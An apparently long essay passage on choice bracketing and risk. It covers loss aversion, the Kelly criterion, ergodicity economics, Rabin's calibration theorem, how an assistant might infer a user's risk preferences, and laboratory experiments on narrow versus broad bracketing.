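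Collins simulated this coin too. After 100 tosses from a start of $100, the 10,000 simulated people had an average of $16,697 and a median of 52 cents. Eighty-six percent had lost money, and one person held 70 percent of all the wealth. After 1,000 tosses the simulated average had dropped to $24, although the expected value is more than 10²³ dollars. That expected value depends on outcomes so rare that none of the 10,000 people got one.

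Broad bracketing does not protect a loss-averse person here. She can lose at most $100, and even weighted 2.25 times (λ = 2.25), that loss is small compared with the average gain of about $13,000. The hundred tosses are therefore worth nearly +13,000 to her, and she accepts a plan that will probably take almost everything she has, as does a risk-neutral chooser.

The outcome depends heavily on whether she makes the bets one after another or all at once. If she could split her wealth equally across a hundred independent coins, toss them together and then repeat, her wealth would typically grow by about 4.9 percent a round. Collins also recommends smaller bets. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the share of wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. For this coin, that share is a quarter, so she would risk losing 10 percent of her total wealth on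 each toss.

| Share invested | Average growth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Median after 100 tosses, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | $159 |
| 25% (Kelly) | 1.25% | 0.6% | $186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | $100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | $0.52 |

Investing half the Kelly share keeps about three-quarters of the typical growth, whereas investing double the Kelly share loses all of it.

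Economists and physicists disagree about why typical growth matters. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators call their case for it "ergodicity economics." A process is ergodic if the average across many parallel cases equals the average over time in a single case, and the bets on this coin don't meet that condition. London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* describes the average over a large group as irrelevant to a gambler, who goes through only one sequence of bets. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou propose that people maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth instead of expected utility.

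Critics reply that this is mostly an old rule with a new justification. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compared how the growth rule and expected utility theory divide savings between a risky fund and a safe one. The growth rule puts a share of (μ − r)/σ² in the risky fund, where μ is its average return, r is the safe return and σ is the risky fund's volatility. Expected utility theory, with a constant relative risk aversion of γ, divides that share by γ. The two agree when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility, but under expected utility theory a person with a γ of 2 should hold half as much of the risky fund. Toda adds that the growth rule has no worked-out answer when people must also decide how much to spend at each stage of life.

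Samuelson raised a related objection decades earlier in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011). He granted that the growth rule will almost certainly beat his own choices in the long run, but denied that this was a reason to give up his own taste for risk. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) defends the Kelly rule, partly because it maximizes median wealth, but lists among its drawbacks that it can recommend extremely large bets when the odds look very good.

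Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, argue that expected utility theory needs no assumption about averages over time, since it also applies to a choice made only once. They also give an example where ranking by growth rate favors a much worse choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides her wealth by a thousand each round with certainty, which leaves her with less than a cent. The second multiplies it by ten each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping out practically all of it. The second process gives her a better than 99.9 percent chance of finishing with $10 million, but the rare disaster is so extreme that this process has the lower growth rate. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, and it depends on there being only three rounds, because the disaster would eventually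 happen in an endless series.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested the growth rule, but the interpretation of its results is disputed. Meder and colleagues had people choose between gambles that changed their money by fixed amounts on one day and by proportions on another. Their choices were roughly risk-neutral for the fixed amounts and roughly logarithmic for the proportional ones, as the growth rule predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the payments came from ten randomly chosen rounds out of 312, and that the proportional gambles were harder to assess, which could make people cautious. Collins asks why people who maximize growth would treat the money in the experiment as their whole wealth. Growth maximizers with savings outside the laboratory should have been close to risk-neutral on both days, so the participants' behavior looks like narrow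 bracketing.

Ergodicity economics is still disputed. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argued that it rests on a misunderstanding of utility theory and needs psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) replied that Ford and Kay were the ones who had misunderstood, and Ford and Kay answered that their criticism still stood.

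An assistant can handle this coin without taking a side. A person with constant relative risk aversion refuses to stake everything on it if her γ is above about 0.5, half the value for logarithmic utility. If she refuses one toss, she also refuses a hundred, because her willingness to take a proportional bet doesn't depend on her wealth, just as willingness to take a fixed bet doesn't under constant absolute risk aversion. Compounding hardly matters for small decisions. For someone with $50,000, it reduces the average $28 benefit of declining one warranty by about 12 cents. It matters far more for an assistant that borrows to invest or reinvests all the proceeds.

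### Fewer repeats than planned

A bundle may also turn out smaller than the assistant expected. With λ = 2.25, one of Samuelson's tosses is worth −12.5 to her and a pair is worth +37.5. If she isn't sure there will be a second toss, she should accept the first only if the chance of a second is above 25 percent. Declining warranties takes slightly more repetition to become worthwhile, since declining two is worth about −1 to her and declining three about +14.

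Uncertainty about when a series of bets will end can also help. Stefánsson points out that the backward reasoning against accepting the series doesn't start if a person never believes that the bet in front of her is the last.

The more awkward case is when she stops because of the losses. Suppose she buys the items one at a time, learning whether each breaks before she buys the next, and after the first repair bill she dismisses the assistant and goes back to buying warranties. If one of the first six items breaks, she ends up worse off than if she had always bought warranties, because five saved premiums don't cover a net loss of $340. The chance that she ends up worse off is 39 percent, compared with 7 percent if she keeps to the plan. Her average saving drops from $560 to $284, and the value of the plan to her from +513 to about +183.

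Declining is still worthwhile, even for someone this impatient. As long as each bet has a positive average, quitting early cannot make the average total negative. But if she has only three purchases ahead of her, the same habit reduces the plan's value from about +14 to −1. An assistant that knows its user is likely to quit after a bad start should therefore count fewer future decisions and count the unlucky early ones in full.

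The same thing happens with Samuelson's tosses. If she quits as soon as she is behind, she has a 62 percent chance of leaving with a $100 loss. Her average gain from a planned hundred tosses falls from $5,000 to about $1,980. Most users who quit this way would remember losing money on the assistant's advice, although the advice was good.

### Probabilities that are wrong every time

Good and bad luck tend to offset each other over many bets, but a mistaken probability biases every decision in the same direction. Suppose the assistant believes that 8 percent of items need a repair and the true figure is 17 percent. Declining a warranty then loses $8 on average instead of saving $28. The expected total loss is $160 over 20 items and $1,600 over 200.

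An assistant that is unsure of the true repair rate can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose it gives a 75 percent chance that the rate is 5 percent and a 25 percent chance that it is 17 percent. The average is still 8 percent, so the calculation for a single decision doesn't change. But including the uncertainty raises the chance of ending up worse off from 7 to 12 percent with 20 items, and from 0.03 to about 19 percent with 200. This chance approaches 25 percent as the number of items grows. Beyond a certain point, more decisions increase the chance of a loss because good luck is less likely to offset a high repair rate.

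Shared uncertainty about the repair rate acts like correlation. In this example it is equivalent to a ρ of less than 0.04, which would be easy to overlook.

The way the assistant chooses bets makes the problem worse, because if it accepts every bet that looks favorable, it will accept too many whose odds it has overestimated. Suppose it is offered a hundred bets that each lose $5 on average, and the errors in its estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10. About 31 of these losing bets will look favorable, and the assistant will accept them.

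This gives narrow bracketing an advantage that the earlier arguments did not include. A person with λ = 2.25 who judges one warranty at a time declines it only if the chance of a repair is below about 7.3 percent. Declining saves money on average whenever the chance is below 15 percent, so she has a wide margin for error in her estimate. If she judges twenty warranties together, her limit rises to between 12 and 13 percent, and most of that margin disappears. Pooling is still better when the estimates are good, but it depends more on their accuracy.

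Proportional bets are even more sensitive to error. If the assistant thinks the coin from the previous example lands heads 55 percent of the time, when it is actually fair, it will invest 47.5 percent of her wealth under the Kelly rule instead of 25 percent. This five-point error eliminates about four-fifths of the typical growth.

Experience corrects a wrong estimate only slowly. If 8 percent of items need repair, the chance of four or more repairs among twenty items is 7 percent. If 17 percent do, the chance is 45 percent. That many repairs should make the assistant doubt the lower rate, but not rule it out. The assistant also needs to be able to change course. Stefánsson describes how Sweden opened its schools to private providers in the 1990s, a reform that he says most experts now consider harmful overall. The new providers had an interest in keeping it, so the harm could recur for each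 new group of pupils. A household could similarly be stuck with a long contract that the assistant signed because of a bad estimate.

### Checks before pooling

For the warranties, an assistant could first list events that might damage several items at once and check whether she could pay the $6,800 that the worst of them would cost. It should also check how low her savings might fall along the way. If one early repair would put her into expensive debt, the assistant could buy warranties on the first few items and decline the rest once she has a reserve.

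It should then recalculate the plan assuming she drops it after the first repair, counting only purchases she is fairly sure to make. Finally, it should find the repair rate at which its advice would change, here between 12 and 13 percent, and compare that rate with repair records for the actual products. If there are few records, it can decline a few warranties first and compare the results with its forecast. For investments, the check on errors is a reason to stay well below the Kelly share, because investing too little reduces growth less than investing too much.

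These checks resemble conditions that Daniel Kahneman set for a standing risk policy, a rule a person adopts in advance for a class of risky choices. Declining twenty warranties would pass them for someone with a stable income and a few thousand dollars in savings beyond the cost of the worst surge. Cancelling her fire insurance to save the premium would fail them, because she has only one house and could not afford to rebuild it.

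## What single refusals reveal about a person's preferences

The checks on pooling used a λ of 2.25 for the household. An assistant would have to estimate that number, usually from the person's earlier choices. Those choices depend on both her attitude to risk and which risks she adds together, and the assistant observes neither directly.

Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, note that every economic model assumes some bracket, usually without stating it. Systems that learn preferences from choices do the same. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that any method for inferring what a person wants from how she behaves contains a model of her behavior. A common one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score and assumes that she usually picks the option with the higher score, more reliably when the gap is large. For a coin toss, the designer sets the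 bracket by choosing whether to score a gain of $200 and a loss of $100, her total wealth after each result, or her total for the year.

### Two readings of one refusal

Suppose a woman refuses Samuelson's toss, and a program is used to infer her preferences from that refusal. If she is modeled as having constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over her total wealth, her refusal implies a coefficient r of at least 0.0048 per dollar.

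This has a strange consequence. Under CARA, utility has a ceiling that no gain can lift her above. If her present utility is −1, an enormous prize brings it close to 0, and a loss of L dollars brings it to −e^(rL). She therefore refuses an even chance of losing L against winning any sum at all when

0.5 × e^(rL) ≥ 1, or L ≥ 0.693/r

With r at 0.0048, the first program predicts that she would not risk more than about $144 on a coin toss, even to win a billion dollars.

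The second program assumes that she is loss averse and that she judged the toss on its own. It infers only that λ is above 2. If λ is 2.25, she would accept an even chance of losing $145 or winning anything over about $326.

Both programs fit her refusal, but they give different advice about bundles of tosses. The first advises against any number of independent tosses. The second recommends ten tosses unless λ is above about 14, and a hundred unless it is above about 30,000. Watching her refuse the same toss again would not distinguish between them, because both predict that she would.

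### Rabin's calibration theorem

Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows that the billion-dollar refusal does not depend on the CARA formula. The theorem assumes only that she maximizes expected utility over total wealth, that each extra dollar matters no more to her than the one before, and that she refuses a small bet over a range of wealth levels. In one of Rabin's examples, a person who, at every wealth level, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

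The argument is short for Samuelson's toss. Let the last $100 she owns be worth one unit of utility. She refuses the toss, so the next $200 must be worth less than one unit, and the second half of that $200 less than half a unit. If she were $200 richer she would refuse again, so the following $200 is worth less than the $100 just below it, which is less than half a unit. The $200 after that is worth less than a quarter, and so on. All the money she could ever win is worth less than

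1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units

Losing $200 makes her at least two units worse off, because the second $100 she loses matters at least as much as the first. She must therefore refuse a coin toss that risks $200, however large the prize.

The range of wealth over which she must refuse the toss can be quite narrow, which matters because nobody has watched her refuse it at every level. If she would refuse it at every level from $200 below her present wealth to $1,800 above it, the same reasoning shows that she would not risk $300 for an even chance of $200,000. She could avoid this conclusion only if her attitude to the toss changed within a couple of thousand dollars of whatever wealth she happened to have, as it does for someone at a kink in their utility function.

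Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes a different objection from James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. If utility depends on what she wins or loses today, a refusal today implies nothing about how she values her hundred-thousandth dollar. This is correct, so Rabin's theorem does not refute the axioms of expected utility theory. But measuring every bet from zero, whatever she has won before, amounts to using a moving reference point. A program that uses utility of income therefore assumes a narrow bracket.

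Schechter tested the idea with bets and income data from Paraguay. Assuming people had to consume their winnings at once, their choices implied an average relative risk aversion of about 2, which is ordinary. Under the more realistic assumption that they could save, the figure was in the thousands. Schechter took this as evidence of narrow bracketing.

Giving up expected utility does not remove the difficulty either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility. According to Ke and Zhang, others have responded by proposing reference dependence and narrow framing, in which a person evaluates a gamble apart from her background wealth.

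The background-risk theorem of Mu and colleagues also suggests that people who refuse small favorable bets are not considering their other risks, so the second program starts from the more believable assumption for small stakes. Ellis and Freeman's laboratory results support this assumption too, since narrow bracketing best described most participants.

### Options she never considered

The traveler's twenty refundable tickets are a larger sample, but the inference still depends on the bracket. The table shows what three programs would conclude from them.

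| Assumption about the traveler | What her choices imply | Advice on twenty cheap tickets |
|---|---|---|
| CARA over total wealth | r of at least 0.0037 | Refuse |
| Loss averse, judges each trip alone | λ of at least 1.8 | Accept, unless λ is above about 10 |
| Loss averse, judges the year's total | λ of at least about 10 | Refuse |

Although the third program brackets broadly, it keeps buying refundable tickets because it assumes that she brackets broadly too. It therefore interprets her purchases as a deliberate rejection of a plan that would save $400 a year on average, and infers that she has an extraordinary fear of losses.

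Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Ellis and Freeman similarly describe narrow bracketers as people who act on a sensible preference but misperceive which options they have. The traveler compared two tickets twenty times and probably never considered a plan to buy twenty cheap ones.

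Freedman and colleagues simulated errors about which options a person had considered, using small grid worlds where a robot watched the person's route and inferred what the person cared about. The errors often did no harm. They can even cancel out on average if the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few and the person would choose the same option either way. The second condition fails for bracketing, because a loss-averse traveler would choose differently if she considered the whole year. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and the best option was one that only the robot had considered. In extreme cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's actual preferences.

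A program can also identify a person's bracket correctly and still misjudge their attitude to risk. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated people choosing between the movements of a robot that had to get past pedestrians. Some simulated users followed expected utility, while others followed prospect theory, with a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 or 3, and overweighted rare events. One learning program assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the user's goals.

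For the loss-averse users, the prospect-theory program chose better movements and kept improving with more data, while the simpler program's error stayed higher. The simpler program could fit their caution only by distorting its estimates of what they cared about, such as how much they minded the robot passing close to someone. It did better for the users who followed expected utility. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the programs with real people. The prospect-theory program also scores each movement separately against a reference point, which builds in narrow bracketing. It could recover λ correctly from a user who judges single movements, but would overestimate the loss tolerance of someone who had been thinking about the whole journey.

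### Questions that separate the hypotheses

*Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021), by Francesco Fallucchi and Marc Kaufmann, shows that an observer can tell narrow from broad bracketing if and only if the person would pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another. Someone could then exploit a narrow bracketer by selling her the bundle in the choice where she values it more and buying it back in the choice where she values it less.

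Suppose a woman with a λ of 2.25 already has to play one of Samuelson's tosses, and a friend offers to release her for $5. At the same time, she receives $150 and can spend $45 of it on a second, independent toss. Judged alone, the toss she has is worth −12.5 and paying $5 is worth −11.25, so she pays. Buying the second toss would leave her with $305 or $5, which averages $155 and involves no loss, so she buys it. She ends up with one toss and $100, but if she had refused both offers, she would have had one toss and $150.

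If a person's preferences are additive, meaning that the value of each thing doesn't depend on what else she has, she makes the same choices whether she brackets narrowly or broadly, so nobody can tell from her choices which she does. With independent money bets, this happens if she is risk neutral or has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A program that assumes CARA therefore cannot learn how she brackets from independent bets, however many it observes.

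Correlated bets can still reveal it. Suppose the assistant knows only that a person refuses a single toss, and asks whether she would accept:

- ten independent tosses, offered as one package;
- a second independent toss, when she already has to play one;
- a bet on tails, when she already has the same bet on heads of the same coin.

| How she chooses | Ten tosses | Second toss | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
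| CARA, broad bracket | No | No | Yes |
| CARA, narrow bracket | No | No | No |
| λ = 2.25, narrow bracket | Yes | No | No |
| λ = 2.25, broad bracket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row has a different pattern. The package of ten shows her attitude to a total that somebody else has added up. The other two questions test whether she does the adding herself, so they should not display the combined outcomes. Taking the bet on tails would guarantee her $100, so refusing it is hard to explain except by a failure to combine the two bets. *Too risky to hedge* (Zheng and Zhou, 2025) used the same idea in an experiment, since narrow bracketers overlook chances to hedge the risks they already have.

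The table covers only four types of people, and someone with a λ of 20 would refuse the ten tosses too. The tests in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* do not assume any particular attitude to risk. They pair the same choice with different other choices and check whether the person decides it the same way each time, as a narrow bracketer must. A broad bracketer may change her answer to one choice, but the totals she chooses must be consistent with a single preference.

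Whether a person appears to bracket narrowly or broadly can depend on the test. When Fallucchi and Kaufmann tried to exploit their participants by varying amounts of money, they classified 50.3 percent as narrow bracketers and 14.6 percent as broad. When they relied on violations of expected utility instead, they classified 13.6 percent as narrow and 46.3 percent as broad. An assistant should hesitate to label its user based on one kind of question.

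The same problem affects the measurement of patience. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* explains that if people compare an experimenter's offers of earlier or later cash with what they could earn or borrow elsewhere, their choices reveal market interest rates rather than their patience. Their choices reveal their own discount rates only if they ignore these outside options. The evidence from the paper's experiment suggested that participants did not compare the offers with outside options.

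Ordinary purchases seldom form the right combinations, so the assistant usually has to ask. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related result about people who learn by trial and error. Someone who succeeds 80 percent of the time but fails to notice a quarter of her successes behaves exactly like an unbiased person who succeeds 60 percent of the time, so no amount of watching their actions can distinguish them.

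Biechy and colleagues also showed that an observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict their expectations, by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user abandons it. This test doesn't work for the person who misses successes, because she sees every failure correctly. The researchers' models don't cover bracketing, and a travel assistant can't reasonably cancel trips to see how its user reacts. But it can vary what it offers her, which would disrupt her much less.

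### Preferences and mistakes

The questions above work only if she acts on a stable preference within some bracket. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming this. They modeled a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. They proved that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior. The proof is almost trivial, since one possible planner produces the behavior whatever she wants.

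The traveler's choice of refundable tickets therefore has many possible explanations. She may dread each loss and sensibly pay to avoid it, or she may want to save money over the year but fail to add up the extra fares. She may have no preference and buy by habit. She may even want the opposite of what her choices suggest, and always choose whatever serves her goals worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler theories does not rule out the last two explanations, silly as they are, when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program. The habit explanation is among the simplest available, and the reversed one is about as simple as the sensible account it reverses. More data cannot help, because they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what the person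 wants or how well she plans that cannot come from observation.

This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because every working program already restricts the possible planners. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that an inferred reward function can carry over to new environments even when the data do not fully determine it, provided the observed environments differ enough. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share normative assumptions a designer could use. Most people would probably agree that the woman who paid $50 to swap one toss for an identical one made a mistake, but they would agree much less about the traveler. The three questions could show that the traveler judges each trip alone, but not whether she would consider that a mistake.

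### Measures of a user's attitude to risk

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, reviewed the ways an AI system might measure its user's attitude to risk. They judged each by its validity (whether it measures that attitude and not something else) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

Some researchers advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries, the usual tool of behavioral economics. Typically, the user works down a list of paired bets, and the system records where she switches from the safer to the riskier one. A travel assistant might ask her to choose between a journey that is equally likely to take 14 or 16 hours and one that is equally likely to take 10 or 20, so that both average 15. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and that raising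 the stakes increased their caution only when the money was real. Different methods also give different rankings of who is most cautious, so correcting for a consistent overestimate or underestimate would not be enough.

Observing actual choices is a more valid measure of preferences, especially when the system will later make choices of the same kind. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that the system may assume the user compared more alternatives than she did, which is the mistake in the peanut example. People asked to recall particular decisions may misremember them or adjust their answers to look good. Data about similar people can provide a starting estimate but risks stereotyping the user.

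Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that a general question about willingness to take risks, though crude, gave a fairly reliable estimate of risk tolerance and predicted behavior in experiments with real payoffs. Answers about driving, health, careers and money had correlations of about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained around 60 percent of the variation. Someone could therefore still take risks when catching flights but be cautious with a pension.

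Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose that the user rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and that the system assign her to one of five broad classes. In their example, a user who answers 4 to 6 reaches the airport three hours before an international flight, and one who answers 2 or 3 gets there four hours before. The system then adjusts to her choices and feedback in each domain separately.

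This is a sensible way to find out roughly how cautious someone is, but it does not measure whether she brackets risks narrowly or broadly. The scale sets a level of caution for each action separately. Over twenty international flights a year, a traveler who answers 3 spends twenty more hours in airports than one who answers 5, and the procedure never shows her that total. Keeping what the system learns within each domain makes sense when attitudes differ between domains, but it prevents the system from detecting when her risks in one domain offset her risks in another.

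The coin-toss questions have the opposite weakness, since they are hypothetical lotteries of the kind that Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust. They advise anyone who still wants to ask about preferences to stay within one domain, keep the comparisons coarse, and make them resemble real decisions. An assistant following this advice could tell the traveler that cheap tickets for all twenty trips would save her about $400 in an average year but cost more than refundable ones in roughly one year in eight, and ask whether she wants them. If she says yes but still picks the refundable ticket whenever she is asked about a single trip, the program that inferred a λ of at least 1.8 is probably closest to the truth. Because people tend to underestimate how cautious they will be with real money, the assistant should try the plan on a few inexpensive trips before relying on her answer.

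## Laboratory experiments on how people bracket risky choices

For decades, psychologists and economists have run experiments that offer people the same risks separately and together and check whether their answers match. Asking a traveler about one trip and then about all twenty is a small version of this. Most participants have been students or online volunteers deciding about small or imaginary sums, so the results are better evidence about how people add up risks than about how they manage their savings.

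### Two decisions on one page

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions together and told them to look at both before answering:

- a sure gain of $240 (A), or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000 and otherwise nothing (B);
- a sure loss of $750 (C), or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise nothing (D).

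Of the students, 73 percent chose both the sure gain (A) and the gamble on the loss (D), and only 3 percent chose B and C. But A and D together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760, while B and C give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. The popular pair has the same odds but leaves the person $10 worse off in each case. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

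Tversky and Kahneman explained this result by diminishing sensitivity, the idea that each extra dollar matters less the further an amount is from the reference point, in either direction. A sure $240 feels better than a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 feels worse than a 75% chance of losing $1,000. People who judge the decisions separately therefore take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. Loss aversion plays no part in this result, because neither decision mixes gains with losses.

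Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with amounts a hundredth as large, in pounds, and paid some participants according to their choices. To make the losses feel real, they emailed people a day in advance to say they would receive £22 for coming, plus or minus whatever they won or lost. They also asked a representative sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices with the original dollar amounts. The table shows Rabin and Weizsäcker's results.

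| Participants and amounts | Presentation | Number of people | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small, paid | Two decisions | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small, imaginary | Two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| Laboratory, large, imaginary | Two decisions | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, small, paid | One choice among four totals | 45 | 0% |
| Survey, large, imaginary | Two decisions | 88 | 66% |
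| Survey, large, imaginary | One choice among four totals | 86 | 6% |

Real payment made little difference at small stakes. The mistake was more common with larger amounts, but those were imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with £1,000 of their own money. Education had no significant effect. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 percent of decisions, on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

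### Separating narrow bracketing from other failures to add

A person who picks A and D did not bracket broadly, but she may not have bracketed narrowly either. Ellis and Freeman point out that no answer to Tversky and Kahneman's question could count against narrow bracketing, because a narrow bracketer could choose any of the four pairs, depending on her attitude to risk. A broad bracketer could choose any pair except A and D, which is dominated. The 72 percent of Rabin and Weizsäcker's paid participants who avoided that pair therefore revealed nothing about how they bracket.

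Ellis and Freeman designed their experiments so that either hypothesis could fail. In the one about risk, 99 people from Canadian student pools divided tokens between two assets. The first asset paid out if a die landed on 1 to 3, and the second if it landed on 4 to 6. One decision had two parts:

- ten tokens, each worth $1 in the first asset or $1.20 in the second;
- sixteen tokens, each worth $1 in either asset.

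A cautious person who judges each part alone might split her tokens evenly between the two assets in both parts. She then receives $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. She would have received $14 on either roll if she had put all ten tokens from the first part into the second asset and fourteen of the sixteen tokens from the second part into the first asset.

Narrow bracketers must divide the same tokens the same way each time. To test this, Ellis and Freeman also presented each part as a decision on its own, and used the ten-token part a third time, paired with a different part. To test for broad bracketing, they added a single decision that offered a similar range of totals directly. A broad bracketer who chose $14 and $14 there had to reach the same totals in the two-part decision.

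Ellis and Freeman tested whether people's risk decisions fit narrow or broad bracketing, allowing for two misplaced tokens. Of the 99 people, 43 passed the full test for narrow bracketing and none passed the one for broad. In two companion experiments, people divided money between strangers or bought imaginary apples and oranges with a known cash value. Across the three experiments, 40 to 43 percent of people were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 percent with broad.

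The remaining people, roughly half, fit neither pattern. To classify them, Ellis and Freeman counted each person's errors under each model and penalized models that allowed many different answers. After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of people, broad bracketing 13 percent, and an intermediate model 6 percent. The 74 percent therefore includes many people who made some choices that a strict narrow bracketer would not have.

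Few people fit the intermediate model, in which a person puts some weight on the total and some on each part. In the shopping experiment, Ellis and Freeman estimated each person's weight on the separate parts, from 0 for fully broad to 1 for fully narrow, and nobody's estimate fell between 0.25 and 0.72. They suggested that narrow bracketing may be a shortcut that people either use or don't, rather than a matter of degree.

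People can still bracket narrowly after looking at both parts of a decision. In online follow-ups, a prompt to "examine both parts" led more people to look at both but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to find the best total but did not choose it. Vorjohann (2020) found a similarly small effect in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*. She showed the same people information about two assets either together or on separate screens with a wait in between, and the amount they would pay for the pair changed relatively little.

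### Offering bets as a package

An experimenter can make bracketing "broad" in three different ways, by offering several bets as a package, showing the combined chances of the package, or letting people see results less often. An assistant could do any one of these without the other two.

In *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992), Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky found that more people accepted five plays of a bet than a single play. Each play had an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. Simple loss aversion predicts a difference. Refusing one play requires a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 4, and refusing five requires one above 49, because five plays lose money overall only if all five are losses, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening.

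Redelmeier and Tversky then asked about a sixth play in two ways. Most people preferred six plays to five, but most refused a sixth when told that they had already played five times and did not yet know the results. The totals at stake were the same in both questions. Someone with a λ of 5 values five plays at about +3,440 and six at +4,125, so she should want the extra one. But if she looks at the sixth play alone, she values it at −250.

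An assistant's user is nearly always in the same position as the people who refused in Redelmeier and Tversky's experiment. She already has many risks whose results she does not know, and she is being asked about one more. Their result suggests that reminding her of the other risks is unlikely to change her answer if she is still asked about the new one separately.

Hadar, Danziger and Morwitz (2021), in *Choice bracketing and experience-based choice*, describe an experiment in which Read and colleagues offered people a bet on each of five days, with an even chance of winning $40 or losing $25. One group decided each morning after hearing the previous result, and the other decided about all five days at the start. On the first day, when both groups had the same information, 32 percent of those deciding daily and 50 percent of those deciding in advance took the bet.

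With a λ of 2.25, one of these bets is worth about −8 and all five together are worth about +21. The package moved choices in the direction that loss aversion predicts, but half of the people who decided about the whole week still turned down the first bet. (The groups also differed in when they expected to hear their results, which may account for some of the gap.)

Many other experiments have found effects in the same direction. *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions* lists eight papers in which people were more willing to accept favorable mixed bets when they would play them many times. But people don't always combine decisions that are presented together. Tversky and Kahneman's students saw both decisions together, and most still chose the dominated pair.

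### Showing the combined chances

People may turn down a package of gambles because they misjudge its total outcome. Klos, Weber and Weber (2005) tested this by asking business graduate students to price simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times and to estimate the likely results. The students correctly expected the spread of totals to widen with more plays, but they made systematic errors about the distribution of totals and overestimated the chance of an overall loss. Their judgments of how risky a gamble was were more closely related to that chance than to the spread.

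In Samuelson's hundred tosses, the chance of an overall loss is 0.04 percent. Someone who considers the tosses together but guesses that the chance is 10 percent may refuse the bundle because she overestimates the risk. An assistant that saw only her refusal might mistake her for a narrow bracketer or for someone with an extreme fear of losses.

In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Benartzi and Thaler found that many people who declined repeated plays of a gamble accepted them once they saw the chances of each possible total. Without seeing those chances, people reacted to how much they could lose on a single play, even when the distribution of totals was the same. Workers also said they would put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns.

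Webb and Shu repeated the gambling part online with 144 people. One gamble, played 90 times, gave a 10 percent chance of winning 75 cents and a 90 percent chance of losing a cent each time. The alternative was a sure $3. The gamble's average total was about $6, and a chart of the totals showed an 87 percent chance of beating the sure amount. Across several gambles like this, an average of 34 percent of people chose to gamble when they read a description, compared with 72 percent when they saw the chart.

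Webb and Shu's second study, with 291 people, tested whether the chart worked only because it drew attention to the number of plays. A third group saw the written description with a block of colored dots for every play, but no totals. About 53 percent of them took the favorable gambles, compared with 63 percent of those who saw only the description and 78 percent of those who saw the totals. The difference between the dots and the description alone was not statistically significant, but showing people the totals measurably increased acceptance of the gambles.

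Seeing the totals also made people less likely to take bad gambles, so a chart does not simply make people more willing to take risks. In the first study, the share who took gambles that lost money on average fell from 42 to 8 percent, and the share who took gambles with no possible gain fell from 43 to 11 percent. Webb and Shu call this a reversal of preference, although fewer than half of the participants took those gambles even from the written description.

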